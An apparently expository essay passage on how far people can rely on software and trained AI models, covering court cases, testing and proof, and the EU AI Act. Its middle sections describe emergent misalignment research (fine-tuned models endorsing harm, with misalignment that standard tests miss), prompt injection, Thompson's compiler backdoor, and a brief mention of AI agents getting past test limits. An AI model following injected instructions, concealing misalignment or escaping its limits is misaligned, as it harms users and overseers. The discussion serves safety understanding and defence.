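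In March Chakrabarti tried again with an amendment that would have replaced the presumption with rules for testing and challenging computer evidence (the text is on Parallel Parliament). Peers who spoke in the debate expected the government to change the rules of court procedure instead. One of them said this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron asked how people were supposed to prove a fault in a system they could not inspect. New procedural rules would have to address that problem to help anyone like the subpostmasters.

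### How far the cases go

These two cases show that software without a will can do serious harm, but they do not show how often it does. We know about the Therac-25 because people died and their families sued, and because a physicist in Texas was persistent. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know both how often software caused harm and how often it worked as it should, and we have neither count.

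Famous cases may also be unusual. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as leaving out a situation nobody thought of, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. A program can follow its specification exactly and still do harm if the specification is wrong. A reader who knows only about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler might therefore rely too much on finding bugs.

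Both systems were also conventional software, so we cannot learn from them whether trained models add a new kind of harm. To find out, we need records of trained models themselves, including records of the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

### Who answers for a program

Courts and legislators have faced the narrower question of whom to hold responsible when a program does something that nobody decided on at the time. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what had effectively been agreed when two programs traded with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set its own prices. In April 2017 a failure in Quoine's systems cut the exchange off from outside prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. B2C2's program no longer had enough data to calculate a price, so it used the fallback price its programmer had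 set, 10 bitcoins for one ether. Quoine's software then bought ether at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate, for customers whose loans it was closing out. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake about the price. This defence, called unilateral mistake, requires that the other side knew about the mistake. No one at B2C2 was watching the trades, so the majority of the court looked at what the programmer had known and believed when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when there were few orders, and the judges did not find that he was planning to exploit other people's mistakes. B2C2 won on this point. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, saying the court should consider what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning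 of the trades.

The majority's method depended on the programs being *deterministic*, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input. The trial judge had compared them to a kitchen blender, and he left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. Determinism may not be quite the right test, because engineers can also run a trained model so that the same input always gives the same output. The programmer's beliefs were informative in *Quoine* because he had written the rule that produced the price, but a developer who trains a model to trade might have no beliefs about what it will do when the orders disappear.

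In a much smaller dispute, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after his grandmother died. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay it. Before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about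 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

*Moffatt* is hardly a ruling about AI, though people often cite it as one. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, and the reasoning would be the same for a page of text typed by a member of staff. The decision also does not bind other courts. It is useful because it shows how little the idea that a chatbot is responsible for itself helped the airline's defence.

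California has barred a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still use other defences, for example by arguing that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

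The European Union takes a different approach in Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Companies have long used licence terms to disclaim responsibility for errors in their software, but the directive does not let manufacturers contract out of this liability.

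The directive would have helped the Therac-25 patients a great deal. Their families would not have needed to find the programmer or show what he knew, and a judge could have ordered the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer had refused, the court would have presumed that the machine was defective. The directive would have helped the subpostmasters much less, even if Britain had stayed in the EU, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or a wrongful conviction in itself.

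### Where learned behaviour strains the rules

In all these examples, responsibility falls on people or their companies, as Bryson thinks it should. This supports the view that the law can keep humans accountable for what software does, but it is poor evidence that software has no agency. Employers have to pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, even though employees have agency. Legislators could believe that an AI system acts for its own reasons and still make the company pay, because the company has the money and can change the system. AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't settle whether an AI can.

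Keeping responsibility with people is harder when a rule depends on what somebody knew or could have foreseen. Suppose a company uses a trained model to answer customers, and the model gives one customer dangerous advice about her medicines that it never gave in testing. Under AB 316, the company cannot argue that the model did this by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the answer. These defences may look much the same to the customer, and Californian courts will have to separate them. They might ask whether the company should have foreseen dangerous advice of *some* kind, which would be much easier for her to prove.

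The EU directive avoids part of this problem because it does not require fault. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove a defect, a judge can presume one, provided the injured person has shown that a defect is likely. But manufacturers are not liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes this exception. Makers of trained models may well rely on it.

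It is also less clear what counts as a defect in an AI model. When the Therac-25 fired an X-ray beam with its turntable set for electrons, something had clearly gone wrong. A cancer model whose makers claim it finds 90% of tumours will miss 10% even when it works as claimed. A patient whose tumour it missed has been harmed, but one miss doesn't prove that the model is less safe than she was entitled to expect. Whether it is less safe depends on how many tumours such a model should find.

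The English presumption has the same difficulty. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, distinguished rule-based systems, semi-automated technologies and complex probabilistic AI in its response to the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, and it considers the presumption outdated for the last of these. Suppose that the police use a trained model to compare a face on a security camera with a database, and that its best match is wrong one time in twenty. When it picks out an innocent man, it may be working exactly as it always does. A court could accept that the computer was working properly and still need to know the model's error rate, how the police tested it, and whether the tests included pictures as dark as the one from the camera.

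## How a trained model differs from written code

A court can check an accounting program's totals against the transactions entered, but it has to ask about a face-matching model's error rates. Comparing written code with a trained model for the same job helps show where this difference comes from.

Suppose a phone company wants to block fraudulent text messages, such as ones pretending to be from a customer's bank. Its programmers could write a *rule filter*. One rule might block any message that names a bank and links to a website less than 30 days old. Another might allow every message from the banks' own numbers.

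The company could instead train a filter on 200,000 old messages that its staff have labelled as fraudulent or genuine. A small *word-weight filter* would have a weight for each of 5,000 words and add up the weights of the words in a message, much as Samuel's program added up the factors in a checkers position. A *language-model filter* would use a model with billions of weights that another company has already trained on a vast amount of text. The phone company could *fine-tune* this model, meaning train it further on the labelled messages, or just send it each message and ask in English whether it is fraudulent.

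### Saying what the filter must do

The programmers can state exactly what the rule filter must do with any message. But the company wanted to block fraud, not new links, and whether a message is fraudulent depends on who sent it and why. A courier or a thief could send the same request for £1.99 to release a parcel. So the rule filter's exact specification only approximates its purpose, which is the kind of error that Leveson and Turner blame for most computer-related accidents.

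The trained filters have labelled examples instead of a specification. The company can still set targets, such as catching 98% of fraudulent messages and blocking at most one genuine message in a thousand. But those targets apply to average performance, so no single mistake violates them.

Most of this difference comes from the job the software does, not from training. If someone trained a model to calculate payroll tax, the tax code would still be a specification, and an auditor could mark every answer right or wrong. But people mostly train models for jobs they don't know how to specify. Ordinary programming has this problem too. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies report for the US Department of Defense, notes that requirements in English are often so imprecise that a program can meet them and still not do what people expected.

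The problem is worst for general-purpose systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that correctness is hard to specify or check when a language model does any task a person might do at a computer. This differs from ordinary software only in degree, but it matters for reliance because a company can't measure how often a system fails without defining failure.

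### Building it

Somebody chose each rule in the rule filter, and a colleague can ask them why, even if the reason was a bad one. Engineers chose the data, model size and training procedure for the trained filters, but nobody chose the weights.

In 2024 the AI policy researcher David Manheim argued from differences like this that AI is not software, but he soon conceded that he had put it badly. In his follow-up, *Technologies and Terminology*, he accepts a reader's comparison that AI is software in roughly the way a human being is chemistry. The description is true, but a doctor who thought only about chemistry would miss most of what matters in a patient. With help from Abram Demski, he also compares deep learning to the arrival of software. A hardware enthusiast in the 1950s could have insisted, correctly, that programs were only states of a circuit, but he would not have predicted that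 programming would become a profession with its own concepts.

This is a good argument for teaching people new concepts, but the phone company can't use it to decide how far to rely on its filter, because a new kind of thing may be more or less dependable than an old one. The same reader also suggested a less dramatic comparison, with an unwieldy spreadsheet that nobody can debug in the usual way. Manheim answers that even such a spreadsheet requires no new concepts.

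People no longer write all conventional code either. The National Academies cite a claim by a partner at the investment firm Y Combinator that AI had generated 95% of the code at a quarter of the start-ups in one 2025 group, though it is unclear exactly what he was counting. If a language model writes the phone company's rules, no person has chosen them, but a programmer can still read them and delete a bad one.

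Choosing a rule differs in kind from letting a procedure set a weight. This difference affects reliance on the filter only indirectly, through what people can later find out about it and change in it.

### Looking inside

Training alone doesn't make a system opaque. If the rule filter blocks a message from a customer's mother, a programmer can find the rule responsible. If the word-weight filter blocks it, the programmer can do nearly the same by listing the words in the message and their weights. "Prize" might count heavily towards fraud and "dinner" slightly against.

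The language-model filter is opaque because its billions of weights act together, and no single weight stands for anything as simple as a word. According to the National Academies, an auditor cannot judge whether such a model is safe by looking at its code. When asked why it blocked a message, the model produces more text, which may not describe what the weights did.

One commenter on Manheim's essay argues that nobody understands large conventional systems either. A bug may lie in the application, the operating system, a driver or the chip, and specialists can spend weeks looking for it. Some rare faults are never explained. Engineers therefore treat the system as a black box and measure how often it fails, and the commenter thinks these methods carry over to AI almost unchanged. Manheim replies that every large software project has people who understand at least large parts of it, whereas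 no one needs to understand a trained model to that extent.

The reply is right about whole systems, and the Therac-25 supports it. AECL's engineers had the source code and still needed a hospital physicist's help to reproduce Malfunction 54. But once they knew what to look for, they could trace the mistake to a particular piece of code and correct it. A language model's mistake may not be located in any one part that people can read and correct.

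Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that reading source code isn't enough either. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), concerns the compiler, the program that turns source code into the numbers a computer runs. It describes a trick with three stages:

1. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a way in for him.
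2. He altered it again so that, whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler, it added both alterations.
3. He compiled this version, then removed the alterations from the source code.

After that, anyone who read the source code of the password program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but the running programs would still contain the trick. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not totally create themselves. David A. Wheeler showed in 2005 that engineers can defend against the trick by compiling the same source code with a second, independent compiler and comparing the results.

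Thompson's lecture undermines the idea that readable software is fully transparent. But his trick requires someone to sabotage the compiler, and the phone company can reasonably assume that nobody has. The language-model filter is opaque even if everyone involved is honest. This is a difference of degree, since small models are readable and large programs are partly opaque, but it is large enough that the company has to rely much more on tests as evidence about the language model.

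### What a test can show

Suppose the company tests a filter on 10,000 messages and it classifies all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

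If a filter's true failure rate were higher than 0.03%, it would pass 10,000 tests in a row less than 5% of the time. A rate of 0.03% still allows 300 failures in a million messages. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the filter would need to pass about three million tests in a row.

This calculation is the same however the filter was built. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued similarly about conventional software, saying that nobody could test a program for long enough to show that it meets the failure rates aviation demands. One failure in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years to observe on a single machine.

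A real fraud filter would get some of the 10,000 messages wrong. If it got 200 wrong, the company could estimate its failure rate at about 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. That may be good enough for a filter whose mistakes mostly do little harm, but it would not be good enough for a radiotherapy machine.

The calculation is also valid only if future messages are like the tested ones. If 9,000 of the test messages came from one fraud campaign and differed only in the customer's name, the company has done far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. Fraudsters also change their wording once a filter starts blocking them, so the old test result is weak evidence of how well the filter will handle the new wording. These problems affect both rule filters and trained filters.

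Programmers can use the rules in written code to choose what to test. A rule about websites less than 30 days old can go wrong at 30 days, so they test 29, 30 and 31. A trained model's answer can also change abruptly, and the National Academies describe how an alteration too small for a person to notice can completely change a neural network's output. But nobody has a list of the inputs where this happens. Attackers can search for them, and an input that causes one network to fail often works against others trained for the same task.

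### What a proof can show

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. A programmer can read a few lines of the rule filter and prove that it lets through all messages from the banks' own numbers, provided that the rule allowing them runs first and its list of numbers is right. Larger proofs are possible but take much more work. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, followed its specification. The core had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof and its tools took about 20 person-years.

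Many conventional programs are far beyond this. There is also a limit in principle. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and Henry Rice later extended this to nearly any question about what a program does. The limit applies only to methods that must work on every program, so engineers can avoid it by writing programs that are easy to prove things about.

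A language model that reads one text message and gives one answer is hard to verify because of the number of possible messages, not because of this theoretical limit, since the model always stops. A 160-character text from the standard set of 128 characters can take about 10^337 forms. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons, and the general problem becomes intractable as such networks grow. A proof about the language-model filter would also need a precise statement to prove, and "blocks fraud" is too vague.

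The company can avoid part of the problem by writing a short conventional program that lets through messages from the banks' own numbers and passes only the rest to the model. The proof that messages from those numbers get through then holds whatever the model's weights are.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing is never enough for a critical system, because engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties it must have. Traditional software can meet this standard because engineers know exactly how it works, but AI components can't. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that engineers treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check their outputs from outside. They call this "safe use of AI" and prefer it to trying to build "safe AI".

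They admit that the approach gets harder as AI does more of the work. A simple program can check the sender's number, but checking whether an unfamiliar message is fraudulent requires something as capable as the filter, probably another trained model. They suggest using a checker that is different from the main system and more reliable. But two models trained on similar data may miss the same messages, a concern supported by the finding that one misleading input often works against several networks.

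The National Academies seem less concerned. They found that the assurance practices for human-written software also apply to software that includes AI. But the committee made no recommendations on how to use AI, because the technology was changing too fast, and it asked for further study of the risks. The two positions are compatible. The phone company should still review its code, test its filter and keep records, but it will learn almost nothing from reviewing the language model's weights.

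### Repairing it

If the rule filter starts blocking genuine messages from a courier firm, a programmer edits a rule and checks what else uses it. The edit can break something elsewhere, so programmers rerun old tests after every change. But they can see exactly which lines changed, and they can often show that some parts of the program do not depend on those lines.

With the language-model filter, the company might fine-tune the model on a few thousand correctly labelled courier messages. This can shift weights that also affect its answers to everything else. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how far such effects can spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised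 Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that AI should enslave humans.

They called this *emergent misalignment*. A "misaligned" answer here promotes harm or otherwise goes badly against what the developers wanted, and the word does not imply that the model has goals. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the results were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the effect was.

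Two comparisons suggested that the content of the training examples caused the effect. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same tasks did not show it. Models trained on the same flawed code also did not show it on the standard questions if the user in those examples had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

The effect isn't limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports that training models on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects caused it, while training them on correct advice about the same subjects did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained to give bad advice about car maintenance suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

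How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that alignment fell in four large models after training on insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight open models of at most 70 billion weights and found no clear link between size and misalignment. One model hardly changed across 13 training sets, while another moved, on average, more than halfway towards the worst possible score. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the insecure-code effect is reliable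 only in very large models, but neither group had the resources to train each model many times.

Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that the effect is avoidable. The models usually learned the coding task before their other answers got worse, so stopping training early prevented the problem in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. That helps only if someone is already testing for misaligned answers on unrelated questions, since otherwise no one would know when to stop.

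The damage may be harder to repair than it first appeared. OpenAI reports that training the affected model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misalignment to zero. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in a smaller model that had learned risky financial advice. But the safe answers they used were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the quick recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar. They take this as a sign that the misalignment and its repair both depend on superficial features of the training data.

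A repaired model can also pass the usual tests and still fail elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models Betley's eight questions as before, then asked them again with an instruction to format the answer as code.

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
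|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have thought that the helpful conversations had nearly solved the problem. It worked better to add them after the insecure code. After 10,000 helpful examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of the questions in code format, still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. After training on the "legitimate purpose" examples, which Betley's team had used as a harmless comparison, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question resembled those examples.

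These experiments used deliberately bad data, whereas the phone company's courier messages would be accurate. Wang and colleagues found that training on natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. The company therefore has little reason to expect its filter to become broadly misaligned, but a change meant for courier messages could still affect the filter's answers about banks. The company should rerun all its tests, including some on messages unlike any in the new training data.

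The OpenAI study also gives some hope that trained models can be inspected. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks down the activity inside GPT-4o into about two million patterns, and looked for ones that had grown stronger after the bad training. One of them was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the badly trained models reduced them. Researchers can learn more this way than by testing a model from outside, though the method falls far short of reading a rule in written code.

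The difference in kind between a trained model and written code is clearest when someone tries to fix them. A change to a program affects the parts of the code that depend on it, and programmers can trace those dependencies. Fine-tuning can affect a model through similarities of meaning that nobody wrote down, so training it on flawed code can change how it responds to questions about crime. Each round of training therefore weakens the evidence from earlier tests, even on subjects that seem unrelated.

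### Keeping instructions apart from data

The rule filter reads a customer's messages but never follows instructions in them. Conventional programs have not always kept data separate from commands. For years, many websites inserted whatever a visitor typed directly into a database command written in the language SQL. This allowed an attack called SQL injection, in which the attacker types text that the database runs as part of the command. A *parameterised query* prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never treat the text as a command.

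A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text. If a phone company asks a model whether a message is fraudulent, the message itself may contain instructions to the model, and the model may act on them, which is called *prompt injection*. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns engineers in the Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to assume that the fix for SQL injection has an equivalent for prompt injection. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, so it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data for engineers to enforce. Developers can train it to prioritize their instructions, or mark which parts are data, but these methods only make an attack less likely.

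He concludes that there may never be a complete fix. His argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't prove that all future models will have the same problem. SQL injection also took a long time to control. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, and are now rare. But engineers had a complete fix for SQL injection and were slow to adopt it, whereas no one has found one for prompt injection.

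This is a difference of kind, but it doesn't separate all trained models from all written programs. A fraudster can fool the word-weight filter by avoiding suspicious words, but he can't give it an instruction, because it only adds up weights. The language-model filter can be made to follow instructions in a message, so in this respect it is more like a human employee than like the rule filter. Much fraud depends on talking employees into following such instructions.

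How much this matters depends on what the system can do. If the filter can only block a message or let it through, a successful attack can at worst get a fraudulent message delivered, which happens sometimes with any filter. If the company also lets the model reply to customers or close accounts, the attacker may be able to do those things too. David C recommends conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do, and passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person would have. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be better not to use a language model for the job.

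### Where European law draws the line

To regulate AI, the EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes it from other software. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and *infers* from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The Act's recitals exclude systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined only by people.

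On that test, the rule filter is ordinary software and the language-model filter is AI. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled as an example of AI. But they exclude some uses of long-established statistical methods, including linear and logistic regression, on the grounds that these do not go beyond basic data processing. Developers often use logistic regression to set the weights in a word-weight filter, so it is unclear whether that filter counts as AI under the guidelines.

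The guidelines also exclude a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula without learning from data. By that standard, Samuel's checkers program would have been ordinary software until it began to adjust its own weights. But the Act can also cover systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded by hand, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, so it doesn't simply separate trained systems from written ones.

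The definition is a reasonable way to decide which systems regulators should look at, but a poor guide to which ones people can rely on. A badly tested rule-based filter may be much less reliable than a well-tested trained one. The Act reflects something like this, since most of its duties depend on what a system is for. A model that screens job applicants faces stricter rules than one that recommends films, even if the two work the same way.

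### Treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people generally exaggerate how exceptional AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should remain in control of, and that they can do so without a breakthrough in making the models themselves safe. They don't claim that AI is trivial or that it works like a spreadsheet.

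One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. The model had no hidden purpose, and people found the problem in the ordinary way, by checking it independently where it was in use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect discoveries like this to slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes are dangerous.

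They also argue that safety often can't be a property of a model. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, nothing available to the model shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The better defences come later, such as filters that scan messages before anyone reads them. The phone company's fraud filter would therefore remain useful however carefully other companies trained their language models.

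The engineering evidence mostly supports their advice. Bloomfield and Rushby, like the National Cyber Security Centre, recommend old methods for the places where trained models are different: outside checks, limited permissions and repeated tests. Emergent misalignment is less of a threat to a company that never assumed its model would stay the same after fine-tuning.

Their optimism is harder to justify where adaptation has to be quick. Hospitals had time to discover that the sepsis program was bad, but Wiener warned that a fast machine may do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing. A fixed barrier like the Therac-20's protective circuits should be enough for a filter that only labels messages, but it may not be enough for AI agents, some of which got past the limits of their tests in 2026. Whether to expect more of this depends partly on what it takes for a program to pursue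 a goal.

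## What would make a program an agent

People who argue about trust in AI use the word "agent" when asking several different questions. One is whether a program can pursue a goal and look for another way through when a barrier stops it, whereas a programming mistake would stay the same. Others are whether a program can keep a promise and whether it can care about a patient.

### Four senses of agency

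In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained that nobody had defined "agent" in a way everyone accepted. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), they distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense works on its own, interacts with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation.

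Arguments about trust need finer distinctions between senses of agency. *Goal-directedness*, the weakest sense, is behaviour that changes as needed to bring about a certain outcome. A heat-seeking missile is goal-directed because it turns when its target turns. *Responsiveness to reasons and commitments* is the ability to act because one has promised to, or because someone is depending on it. The law expects this of a human agent, such as an estate agent, who agrees to act for a client and under the client's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software makes no such agreement. *Feeling* includes pain, pleasure and caring about what happens to someone. A being has *moral responsibility* if others can properly blame it for what it does.

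| Sense of agency | Example | Arguments that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | A heat-seeking missile | That a fixed barrier will contain software, because software won't look for a way round |
| Responsiveness to reasons and commitments | A friend who comes because she promised to | Jones's and Hawley's accounts of trust |
| Feeling | A newborn baby | Ryan's claim that AI cannot have goodwill |
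| Moral responsibility | A competent adult | Holton's view that trusting people means being ready to feel betrayed by them |

The Therac-25 killed people without having agency in any of these senses, and the non-agential accounts of trust don't require any of them.

The missile shows that a machine can have enough agency to be dangerous but, on the agent-centred accounts, too little to be trusted. Proof that a program feels nothing would support Ryan's claim about goodwill, but it wouldn't show that a fixed barrier will contain the program. If AI systems turn out to pursue goals, that won't refute Ryan's argument, because it rests on feeling and responsibility.

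### Treating a system as an agent

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system counts as having beliefs and goals if the *intentional stance* predicts its behaviour well. Someone who takes this stance treats the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and asks what such an agent would do. A person playing against a chess computer does this when she guesses that it will move its threatened queen. Someone who takes the *physical stance* would instead predict the move from the computer's physical make-up and the laws of physics.

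*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three kinds of example from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, so physics predicts its path better. A thermostat is a borderline case because "switch on the heating below 20 degrees" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees". For a game-playing computer, the paper uses the part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that chooses a move without searching through possible continuations. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of this part than the long list of weights needed to describe its mechanism.

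They make this comparison by calculating how probable a *device* description and an *agent* description each make the observed behaviour. A device description states which output follows from which input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best achieves it.

In the test world, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description specifies a move for each combination of what is in front of the triangle (six possibilities) and its last move (four possibilities). That makes 24 combinations with four possible moves each, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible sets of rules. An agent description only specifies one of the four balloons.

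Suppose (the figures are invented) that the triangle takes a path that has a probability of 1 in 50 on the agent descriptions and 1 in 1,000 on the device descriptions. If both kinds of description were equally likely to begin with, then

probability that it is an agent = (1/50) ÷ (1/50 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.95.

A device description would probably have fitted better if the triangle had just followed the walls. The result also depends on what the observer assumes at the start, and Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective.

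This method would classify most conventional software as a device. Anyone who knows the tax rules can predict a payroll program's output exactly, and the programmer of the phone company's rule filter can use its rules to predict what it will block. Nobody can predict what the language-model filter will block from its billions of weights, so people predict it better by assuming that it is trying to block fraud. It therefore seems like an agent partly because its workings are opaque, and that opacity tells us little about whether it would look for a way round a barrier.

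### Whether the system would have adapted

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's method is based only on what a system does, so someone using it can mistake luck for purpose. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. They therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

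Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

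When the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that wants it turns right, but so does a clockwork mouse that can only turn right. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the set-up and giving the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, since the clockwork mouse will keep turning right regardless. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the real mouse chooses left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, left is also the better choice, because the mouse will probably slide right, towards the cheese.

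A further change shows what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse wants only cheese, it no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice. So it was going to the right-hand square only to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

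Suppose, similarly, that a tax program calculates what a company owes, and a fault in the payment system starts doubling every amount. Someone who wanted the company to pay the right tax would halve the figures until an engineer fixed the fault. The program keeps producing the same figures, and the programmers adapt instead. A program that reads the current tax rate from a table would not correct for the fault either, because it responds to an input and not to the effects of its output. Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions are really the programmer's fits this case well.

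It fits trained models less well. Suppose an engineer trains a model to steer a cart by *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded actions more likely, and then freezes the weights. If someone swaps the left and right controls, the model will send the cart the wrong way. More training with the swapped controls would produce a model that steers properly. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the model it produces. People chose the reward, but they did not have to work out how to steer the cart, so the model can achieve an outcome by a method nobody intended.

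Language models complicate this because their input can reveal a change even when their weights are fixed. If the cart's position appears in the text after each move, a language model may start to output "left" to move the cart right. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can adapt when someone tells us that the consequences of our actions have changed. A language model that did this reliably would seem to pass their test by itself, without further training.

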